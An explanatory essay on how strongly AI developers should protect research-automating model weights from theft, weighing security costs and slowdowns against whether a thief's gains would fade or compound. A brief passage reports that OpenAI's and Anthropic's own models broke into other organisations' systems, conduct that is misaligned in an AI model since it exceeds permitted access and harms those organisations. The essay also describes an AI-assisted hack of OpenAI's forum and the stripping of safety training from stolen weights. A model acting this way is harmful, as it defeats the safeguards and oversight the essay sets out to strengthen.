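# How much to spend protecting research-automating AI models from theft when the thief's gains might compound

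## What is being decided, and by whom?

Companies that build advanced AI models have to decide how strongly to protect them from theft. The cheaper levels of protection resemble the ordinary security of a careful technology firm. The strongest are more like the handling of state secrets, and they slow down everyone who works under them. The choice is hardest for a research-automating model, which can do a large share of the work of AI researchers. Its owner uses it to build better models, and a thief could do the same. The owner has to choose a level of protection before anyone knows how much progress a thief could make with the model.

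### What a thief takes away

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until its outputs are good. The finished weights are stored in a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, singled out this file because it concentrates everything that went into training, including computing power, data and improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the report, a thief who copies the weights can skip the training and needs only chips to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. Running a model in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). An engineer can memorise the architecture and leave with it,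 and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

A thief can therefore run a stolen copy at once and train it further without doing any research first. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*. She co-leads a task force of about 40 people working to make the strongest protection available to American developers. Nobody can recall the copy or invalidate it the way a company can invalidate a stolen password by changing it. RAND counts at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

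Doing AI research with the stolen model takes more chips than answering one user's questions, because an automated research programme runs many copies in parallel and tests their ideas in experiments. The copies also need software that isn't in the weights file to read code, launch experiments and check results. To get beyond the stolen model, the thief must train a successor, which also takes computing power, data and engineers.

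Some thieves would struggle to meet these needs. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, so a Chinese laboratory would have much less computing power to run a stolen model than its owner does. The ratio probably overstates the handicap, since the same article puts China's best models only about six and a half months behind American ones, though it credits part of their performance to American help. Six and a half months is therefore a rough estimate of the American lead, meaning the time a follower would need, without theft, to reach the leader's present capability.

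### The scale of protection

Most discussion of how well to guard model weights uses a scale that RAND introduced in its 2024 report. The scale has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to counter one class of attacker. RAND defines the classes by "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), meaning the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it answers | Size of one operation | One measure at this level |
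|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
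| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the system |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also done everything in the rows above. The SL4 cap on output slows theft because frontier weights run to terabytes. If the hardware let out one megabyte a second (an invented figure), a two-terabyte file would take 23 days of uninterrupted leakage to steal, which would give the defenders time to notice. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

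RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its class of attacker. The definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations, and RAND added in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. The scale is best read as a calibrated opinion about which levels of security stop which attackers, because it rests on literature and interviews with 32 experts rather than on a measured rate of break-ins. The experts agreed less about the higher levels.

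RAND has since added to this work. A report retitled in October 2025 covers how the US government and developers could strengthen the industry's security. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) matches safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Insights are harder to guard than weights because they can leak in a conversation, and a developer might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and those for insights ISL1 to ISL5, and use SL for both. In RAND's 2024 report, SL1 to SL5 cover only weights.

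*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a data-centre standard for the highest level on the scale. It aims for protection, productivity and ease of updating together.

### The public record of theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral cases presumably do not count because they were leaks rather than break-ins.

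Several incidents reported since then came near a leading developer but, as far as anyone has said publicly, did not reach its weights. In late July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude models to exploit a flaw in the third-party software behind OpenAI's community forum, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They got into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees whose accounts were connected to internal email. The researchers wanted a bug bounty, a payment for reporting flaws, and meant no harm. More troubling, the hack took under three days, and one of the three estimated that he would have needed two to three months without the models. His estimate is only a guess about his own work, but RAND measures the capacity of its attacker classes in people and months, and if models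 do much of the labour, a small team can mount an operation that used to require a larger one.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee over a recording device allegedly hidden in the company's executive conference room, according to CNBC reporting cited in ASPI's *Alleged Chinese spies courted Australian officials on LinkedIn* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had accessed model weights, source code or customer data. A hidden recorder would in any case pick up plans and research ideas, not the weights, which are terabytes of data.

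Distillation is a separate problem from weight theft, because it copies part of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs. The NSA, CISA and the FBI have warned that AI companies based in China are using it systematically against American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). A company can distil a model through the service open to paying customers, so keeping the weights on an isolated network would not prevent this while that service stays open.

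The lack of publicly known thefts of frontier weights is only weak evidence that the weights are secure. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most advanced attackers go on for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. We would see the same public record whether no one had stolen frontier weights or one or two states had done so quietly. The record is probably evidence against frequent theft by criminals, who would have reason to sell or publish what they took.

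### Three outcomes after a theft

The harm from a theft depends on what the stolen model adds to the thief's own research. Three outcomes cover the range of possibilities, and invented numbers help distinguish them. Suppose that without the stolen model, the thief's AI software doubles in efficiency every twelve months.

A *fading boost* is a one-time speed-up whose effect shrinks as further progress gets harder. For example, if each doubling took the thief twelve months before the theft, the next three might take six, nine and eleven months with the stolen model, and later ones would take twelve again. The theft would then save the thief ten months in total.

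With a *sustained boost*, the thief's research stays faster by a roughly constant factor, and the gain grows for as long as the boost lasts. If each doubling takes eight months instead of twelve, the thief completes 4.5 doublings in three years instead of 3, and 9 in six years instead of 6.

*Runaway compounding* means that each improvement speeds the next, so that progress keeps accelerating until it meets some limit. If the first doubling takes nine months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, even an endless series of doublings would take only 9 / (1 − 0.75) = 36 months. In practice the thief would hit a limit first, perhaps a shortage of chips or a maximum to software efficiency, and the harm would depend heavily on where that limit lies.

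Thiergart expects something close to this last outcome. She describes a "snowball point" at which AI models do many of the critical parts of AI research and progress becomes very rapid. Her argument concerns sabotage more than theft. She says a country whose AI effort is sabotaged at that point might never catch up, and that nobody knows whether the margin for recovery would be days, weeks or months. She offered this judgement in a talk, without modelling to support it.

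In the invented example, the first doubling takes six months in the first outcome, eight in the second and nine in the third. The outcome that matters least in the end therefore starts fastest, and early evidence could easily mislead an owner about which outcome is under way. The owner also runs the same model, usually on more chips, so the thief may gain less relative to the owner than relative to its own earlier position.

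### Two ways to get it wrong

The expected loss from theft is the probability of theft multiplied by the average harm if it happens. A security measure reduces that loss, mainly by making theft less likely. It also costs money and imposes a slowdown cost, which is the research progress lost because security measures get in researchers' way. *Protecting too much* means buying a measure whose total cost is more than the expected loss it removes, and *protecting too little* means forgoing a measure whose total cost is less than that. Both definitions apply at the time of the decision, so a developer that pays for SL4 may have chosen well even if no state ever attacks it, and one that skimps may have chosen badly even if nothing is stolen.

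Spending too little is harder to correct than spending too much. A developer can relax excessive measures, though it can't recover the lost months, and a less careful rival may have used them to pull ahead. After a theft, no later spending can recover the stolen copy. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because RAND expects that some of the work for SL5 may take years. A developer that waits until runaway compounding looks likely might be unable to put the protection in place in time.

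### Who decides

RAND's levels match security measures with the attackers they are likely to stop, but RAND does not say which level anyone should choose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that choice to organisations' "own assessments, priorities, and cost-benefit analyses", so the developer makes the initial decision.

The developer bears the whole burden of security, in money and in slower research, but only part of the harm from a theft. As a made-up example, suppose a theft has a 10% chance of happening and would do $100 billion of harm, a tenth of it to the company, and that a $2 billion security measure would halve the chance. The measure would prevent an expected $5 billion of harm, but only $0.5 billion of that would be the company's, so a company that considered only its own finances would reject it. RAND makes the general point that letting each firm define its own security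 needs is reasonable while the firm answers mainly for its own economic well-being, but becomes a problem when a breach would have broad consequences for society. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies' security commitments are uneven.

Developers can jointly adopt a security standard that a single firm would hesitate to adopt alone. A developer that accepts a slowdown alone falls behind its competitors, but if they all adopt the same standard, each loses much less relative position. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, describes one body that could coordinate such a standard, an industry-supported non-profit that works with six member firms on safety and security. A common standard among American firms would still not slow a foreign rival that ignores it.

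Government has the widest stake in preventing a theft, since harm to national security falls on the public. It also controls things that developers lack. RAND thought reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, and Thiergart argues that SL5, unlike lower levels, needs industry and government to build it together. She suggests that government could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to firms that reach a given level. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national effort to make SL5 available as an option.

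A government might lean towards too much protection, because developers would bear most of the slowdown, but only if it is relaxed about the pace of research. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, by contrast, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", in remarks that 80,000 Hours quotes. An official who thinks this way counts a month lost to security as a national loss, and may want both strong protection and fast research.

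## What does strong security cost?

Strong security requires a developer to pay for equipment, buildings and staff, and to accept slower research. Some equipment and building prices are public, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of the slowdown at any security level. That is a serious gap, because people who work on the problem tend to worry more about lost speed than about hardware costs.

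### Equipment, buildings and staff

The lower security levels are fairly cheap because they overlap with what a careful technology firm does anyway. In 2024 RAND named several measures as urgent priorities and judged most of them feasible. It later extended the scale to algorithmic insights and said that most frontier developers might already be taking the lower-level measures.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls, adapted from a general catalogue kept by NIST, the US standards agency. They address 31 attack methods that RAND rates as highly feasible, and a developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. The published summary doesn't include a price. If 100 security engineers worked on the controls for a full year at $500,000 each, the total would be $50 million. Both inputs are invented to give a rough sense of scale,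 but even twice that amount would be about half of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra.

There seems to be no public estimate of what SL4 costs. The closest available figure for the upper security levels is the price of confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except while a protected part of the chip is working on it. *Confidential AI*, by the technology consultancy Creative Strategies, estimates that renting such machines costs 20 to 30% more than renting comparable standard ones. This is weak evidence, because the consultancy calls the figure a working estimate and because it reflects what customers in regulated industries will pay for reassurance, which may be well above what the protection costs to provide.

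In his proposal for a national effort, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". That sum covers whole data centres, and he does not say how much of it is the extra cost of security. It could be a small part of the total or most of it.

The draft SL5 standard gives a better idea of where the money would go. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to follow the applicable parts of the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Racks that process the most sensitive models would sit in enclosures that weaken electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, so that nobody outside can reconstruct data from them. Data sent between sites would pass through at least two encryption devices from different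 manufacturers. The draft also calls for chips with protections that current commercial products only partly offer. Chip makers have to design these in before manufacture, so a developer must negotiate for them years ahead.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security into a data center from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it. IAPS, the think tank behind the paper, drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security.

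Vetted supply chains are probably the most expensive item. Most chip fabrication and packaging happens in Taiwan, and according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), moving AI supply chains to the United States would take years, a delay that a developer can't avoid by spending more. IAPS more narrowly recommends identifying the key components that now come from China and moving their production to more trusted places. Thiergart also thinks there is no time to move the whole chain to the United States, and would rely on other safeguards to compensate.

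Developers could make a smaller investment today. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that they could now use proven technologies to build SL5 facilities that only run finished models. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other purposes. Those limits would badly hamper a laboratory that changes its software every day.

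### Slower research

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would slow research by restricting how people work with the weights. It keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no connection to the outside. All work that touches the weights directly happens there, including training, running the model and studying its internal workings. Only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and interactive coding is forbidden. A researcher who would normally change a line, rerun the program and look at the result has to submit the change and wait. Two people must approve critical operations. Data from outside is held in a staging area for screening, although no one yet knows how to reliably detect malicious data from a sophisticated attacker.

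The rules on training might hurt a developer more than any of this. Each enclave must sit in a single facility, and any transfer above the cap on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They suggest exchanging updates once a day by physical delivery, but call the idea speculative. A developer with its chips split evenly between two sites might be able to use only half of them for its largest training run.

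The draft includes two measures to keep research moving. On the part of the isolated network outside the enclaves, AI models can write and run experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code. Offices in cities such as San Francisco can also connect to the network, so engineers would not have to live beside the data centre. Thiergart has said it would be extremely hard to persuade them all to "move to the desert".

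Practitioners criticise compartments, which limit each person to the information their job requires, more than any other measure. Thiergart said that the extreme version typical of secret US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She has worked closely with the companies concerned, but she gave no measurement to support this judgement.

The fullest public argument about lost speed comes from Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, which he wrote soon after the release of GPT-4.5, argues that the direct costs of security matter less than the delay. If fewer employees can reach the weights, some of them will find it harder to contribute, and if a company divides up its knowledge, fewer people will look at each problem. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor,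 so a measure that slowed research or product development by, say, 50% would be "simply untenable". The 50% was hypothetical; he did not estimate the effect of any real measure, and he thought that most single measures would slow work much less.

A company slowed by 10% loses a tenth of a month's progress every month. The table assumes that a follower keeps its normal pace and that the lead would otherwise stay constant. The three-month lead represents Brundage's "few months" between companies, and the six-and-a-half-month lead is the rough estimate of the American lead over China.

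| Slowdown | Progress lost per year | Time until a 3-month lead is gone | Time until a 6.5-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 5 years | 10.8 years |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 2.5 years | 5.4 years |
| 25% | 3 months | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 6 months | 1.1 years |

Brundage is clearly right that no company would accept the measure alone if it slowed research by 50%, but a company might well accept a 5% slowdown, since much else would change in five years. The case against strong security therefore depends on how much that security would slow research, and nobody has the data to say. Small slowdowns also accumulate. Five measures that each slow research by 5% would together slow it by about 23%, if their effects multiply.

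Some restrictions would slow research less once AI models did most of the work, because copies of a model don't need phones or video calls, but waiting for human approval could slow it much more. Suppose a round of research takes nine days and a security review adds a tenth day, which makes progress 10% slower. If automation cuts the nine days to one, the same one-day review doubles the length of the round and makes progress 50% slower. A developer could automate the review as well, but it would be trusting software to catch what a human reviewer might have caught. If researchers measured the slowdown today, they would probably underestimate how much the same rules would slow research later.

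### Hires and outside collaborators

Requiring everyone to hold a government security clearance could help keep spies out, but Brundage considers this unworkable for American AI companies because so many non-citizens are critical to them. Thiergart agrees and adds that the clearance process is too slow for the industry. Citing informal figures, she reports that an extremely high share of technical staff are non-citizens, some of whom may be irreplaceable.

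The draft standard replaces government clearances with private vetting. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the government's own, and the company interviews candidates for the two highest levels, along with their references. Staff at the upper levels accept restrictions on second jobs, report foreign contacts and give notice of travel. Those at the top also accept limits on where they can work afterwards. Since the company does the vetting, it could presumably admit a non-citizen whom a government would turn down or keep waiting. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may not be good enough against the most capable states and that government may have to take part, which could bring back the citizenship problem.

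The number of people a company loses depends on how many need the highest level. If 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers could not pass, but only the 50 who handle the weights had to, the laboratory could choose those 50 from the other 700 and lose nobody. The draft is stricter, because it requires every terminal on the secure network to be inside a protected zone and lets only people at the highest level enter a zone without an escort. Read literally, the rule would leave all 300 working under constant escort or off the network. The draft is preliminary, and this rule seems likely to be revised.

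Some researchers would leave because the rules annoyed them. Brundage worries that they would join a nearby competitor or, worse, move abroad. They would take their knowledge with them, so a measure that protects the model weights could also spread some of the lab's insights.

Outside collaborators face the same barriers. Many university researchers and safety evaluators only need to send a model questions and study the answers, but they can't do this remotely if the network has no outside connections. They would have to visit a secure site and work under escort. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need the weights and would have to work in an enclave. A developer could give partners an older or weaker model instead, but that would be of little use to an evaluator looking for dangers in the newest one. Nobody seems to have estimated the value of this lost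 work. Part of the loss from reduced outside evaluation is to safety, since the developer gives up a chance to discover its own mistakes.

### Delayed products

Customers can't reach a model on an isolated network. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open question whether a developer could serve users at all under SL5. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less for a company close to fully automated AI research, because a model's value would then come more from internal use than from sales. That seems plausible for a short period, but over a longer one the company would still need revenue or investors to pay for its chips.

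Restricting who may use a model can also disrupt access for everyone. According to the newsletter siliconsandstudio, Anthropic suspended two models worldwide until 30 June 2026 because it could not verify users' nationality in real time, as government controls required. Those controls covered access to a service, not the security of weights, but a nationality rule inside a laboratory could cause similar disruption.

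There is a published estimate of the cost of delay, though not of delay caused by security. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and found that opening it a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its total value. That is roughly $10 million for each week of delay. If the cost scales with size, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $100 million a week, and three extra months of secure construction would cost about $1.3 billion. The model covers only the value of the data centre, so it leaves out any competitive advantage the developer loses during the delay.

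Developers have accepted delays of some weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training during August, with its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both companies paused after public embarrassment and after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, and neither was trying to prevent the theft of weights. They also paused in the same summer, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone.

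A two-week pause is also much easier to accept than a permanent slowdown. The pause loses about 4% of one year's research, while a 10% slowdown loses the equivalent of more than five weeks every year that the rules stay in force.

### What secrecy cost in wartime

Nobody has measured the slowdown in AI, but there is good evidence on secrecy in other technologies. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, in fields that included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An inventor under such an order could not disclose the invention or receive a patent for it. The government lifted nearly all the orders together at the end of November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this episode to estimate how secrecy affects later research.

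Gross compared secret patents with other patents of the same type and filing year, then checked whether the secret ones did worse when they had been secret for longer. Because secrecy ended on a common date, an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for about five years, while one filed in mid-1945 stayed secret for only a few months. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would mislead, because officials deliberately chose important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents went on to receive over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year.

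Patents kept secret for longer during World War II were cited less, at least for firms without government research contracts. Relative to other patents of their year, these firms' secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at all than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. Gross also estimated that secret patents filed in 1945 received about 1.65 times as many citations as those filed in 1940. The shortfall in citations to the earlier patents came mainly from patents filed three to four years later and then faded. He interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, since the knowledge came back into use once it was public. Secrecy also added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent on applications from 1940 and 1941, doubling the usual time.

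Secrecy also held back products. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy were in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups of terms did not differ significantly. Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government research contracts accounted for most of the shift.

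The policy does seem to have protected the technology. Until 1945, terms from secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than other terms were, and then their use jumped.

Only part of this applies to model weights. Wartime secrecy kept ideas from outsiders who would have built on them. The weights of most leading American models are already closed, so guarding them better wouldn't take away anything outsiders have now. AI developers can also keep selling access to a protected model, whereas a firm under a secrecy order often could not sell its invention. In both respects, protecting weights should cost less than the wartime orders did.

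The comparison is closer for compartments and for attempts to keep algorithmic insights secret, since both cut researchers off from results they would otherwise use. Even there, the study is better evidence that secrecy slows research than of how much it does. Gross measured patents and citations, so a 15% gap in the chance of being cited does not mean that research ran 15% slower.

Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations for the inventions of government research contractors. These firms could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and they had the government as a customer. Gross did not test which of these advantages protected them. If it was the option to ask permission, an AI developer that divides its research into compartments could reduce the harm to research by giving researchers a quick way to request access to each other's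 work.

### Cheap measures and costly ones

Brundage's case that strong protection can be affordable depends on model weights being easier to protect than algorithmic ideas. He suspects that protecting a large share of the ideas would cost too much because they leak so easily. The weights are too large to memorise, and very few people need to handle the file directly. Even researchers inside a company mostly use the model through an interface that returns answers and never the weights. He compares the weights to the private keys that underpin secure websites, which would be worth billions to a thief. Specialists keep those keys in vaults while billions of people rely on them every day.

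IAPS also calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size. RAND is more hopeful than Brundage about protecting insights, and thinks practical steps can substantially reduce the risk that they leak.

If Brundage is right, two of the most useful measures are also among the cheapest. A developer can reduce the number of people who can copy the weights, which costs little if most of them never needed that access. It can also install the SL4 cap on outgoing data. Researchers should rarely notice the cap, because the model's ordinary answers are small compared with the weights file.

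The cap could hinder a research-automating model, which produces far more text than a model answering questions for a few employees. Suppose 10,000 copies each write 100 tokens a second, at four bytes a token. A channel wide enough for the resulting four megabytes a second would also let out a two-terabyte file in under six days. The developer then has to choose between a loose cap that allows this and a tight one that constrains the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send out less, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. If the reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, the channel could be a tenth as wide, and the same theft would take 58 days. They also suggest sending out only high-level plans for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. That would reduce the output further, but the weaker models would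 probably do the work less well.

Full isolation and vetted supply chains are far more expensive. Isolation mostly eliminates the saving that Brundage describes, because it affects everyone who works on the network, including the many researchers who never touch the weights. Supply-chain vetting probably slows daily research much less, but it needs cooperation from chip makers and component suppliers that no AI developer controls.

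Some of these costs would fall if developers shared them. Brundage proposes public funding for confidential computing, which by all accounts could not yet handle weights as large as those in commercial products. He also wants designs for secure interfaces to be published openly, so that each company doesn't have to invent its own. He thinks very good security will always have some cost, and that nobody will know how low it can go until someone tries to reduce it.

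Developers can also pay for some of the security work without slowing their research. Nevo points out that developing the tools for SL5 does not itself delay research, which slows only when a company starts using them. A developer or a government could therefore pay for designs, chips and a secure building in advance, but wait to isolate the network and impose the strictest access rules until a model seemed to justify them.

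## What would a thief gain, and would the gain grow or fade?

Whether an AI model justifies the strictest measures depends on how much progress a thief could make with it. A standard economic growth model distinguishes between fading boosts, sustained boosts and runaway compounding. Several research groups have applied it to AI, using it to track software efficiency, roughly the amount of useful work a fixed set of chips can do.

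### How long each doubling takes

Suppose AI models do all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and the research done per month is proportional to the number of copies running. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the research done per month, because the same chips can run twice as many copies. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more research than the last.

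How quickly research gets harder depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies cumulative research by 2^(1/r). At r = 0.7 that factor is 2.69, so each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research as the one before. But the copies also do research twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2.69 / 2 = 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes three months.

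| r | Research per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | First four doublings (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 3, 4.04, 5.43, 7.31 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |
| 1.3 | 1.70 | 0.85 | 3, 2.56, 2.18, 1.86 | 9.6 |

The boost fades if r is below 1, is sustained if r is exactly 1, and compounds at a runaway pace if r is above 1. The r = 0.7 and r = 1.3 cases are only ten months apart after four doublings, but twelve doublings would take about 25 years at r = 0.7, three years at r = 1 and 17 months at r = 1.3.

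A fading boost can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a case where the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. The first year would bring 30 doublings, or about five years of progress at the recent rate, and the second only about a year and a half's worth.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that research input rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers, which overstates the input. Research also needs experiments, which use chips, and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden (2025) account for both in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by adding a second parameter, p, so that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Setting p to 1 gives the simple formula, but their median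 assumptions imply 0.3. Four doublings then take 13.8 months at r = 0.7 and 11.2 months at r = 1.3. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but an observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart during the first year.

Software efficiency must also have a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it is 6 to 16 factors of ten above the efficiency of the first AI that fully automates AI research, though they admit to a fair amount of guesswork. In their simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at their median of 1.2 and the ceiling is ten factors of ten away, r drops below 1 after about six doublings, when software is about 64 times as efficient as at the start. Progress then slows, so the acceleration ends early if r starts only slightly above 1.

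Progress could also stall because AI improves only some parts of the software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a "growth spurt". If two processes each account for half the computing cost and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI might get much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, without improving as much at other work. A thief whose AI improved in this way would have very efficient software but might not have a much more dangerous model.

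The assumption of full automation also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the tasks that only humans can do limit the pace of research until better AI can do them. If a tenth of the work still took people as long as before, research could go at most ten times faster, however quickly the AI worked.

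Some omissions make the formula overstate a thief's progress, but holding the number of chips fixed makes it understate progress for anyone who is still buying them.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate r from fields where people improved software. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate the gain in playing strength from each update. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, converts those gains into equivalent amounts of extra computing time and measures research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That weakly suggests a fading boost, but 1 is little more than one standard error away.

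Epoch AI's central estimates for four other fields are all above 1: 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. But each rests on a single average growth rate, and none is above 1 by a statistically significant margin, so Epoch AI gives the chess figure more weight. Eth and Davidson prefer the computer vision estimate because computer vision, unlike the chess algorithms Epoch AI studied, relies on deep learning, the technique behind current AI.

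Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards. Developers also improve models after the main training run, which might double r, and more capable models do better research, which might double it again. Their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4.

Five months later, Davidson and Houlden, also writing for Forethought, started from the same computer vision figure and made downward adjustments as well.

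| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The final figure is very sensitive to the second row. Davidson and Houlden doubled r there as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With a factor of 1.7, the chain would end at about 1.0, and with no adjustment for capability, it would end at about 0.6.

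They put r between 0.4 and 3.6 and estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least initially. That estimate comes from spreading probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, which places 58% of it above 1, where progress accelerates. The same reasoning with a range centred slightly lower would give lower odds.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

Davidson and Houlden assume that extra AI researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, better-designed experiments and more thought can replace chips, and progress can keep accelerating. If it is below 1, the number of chips sets a ceiling on research input, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

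Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 from one version of their model and −0.10 from another. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

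The two versions differ on whether research depends on raw computing power or on experiments close in size to the latest model. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and laboratories used far more of it per employee. If raw computing power matters, they were readily replacing labour with chips. But frontier models also grew, so if useful experiments have to be close to them in size, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. In that case, laboratories shifted their spending towards experiments even as the price rose, which suggests they had no good substitute for them.

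Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and do not claim to know which version is right. They also had to assume that every laboratory's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs. The elasticity would be the same for any constant ratio, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

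Whitfill and Anson Ho later revisited the question in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. According to an automatically generated summary on the EA Forum, they find that allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1, because they give computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research and AI labour only the remaining third.

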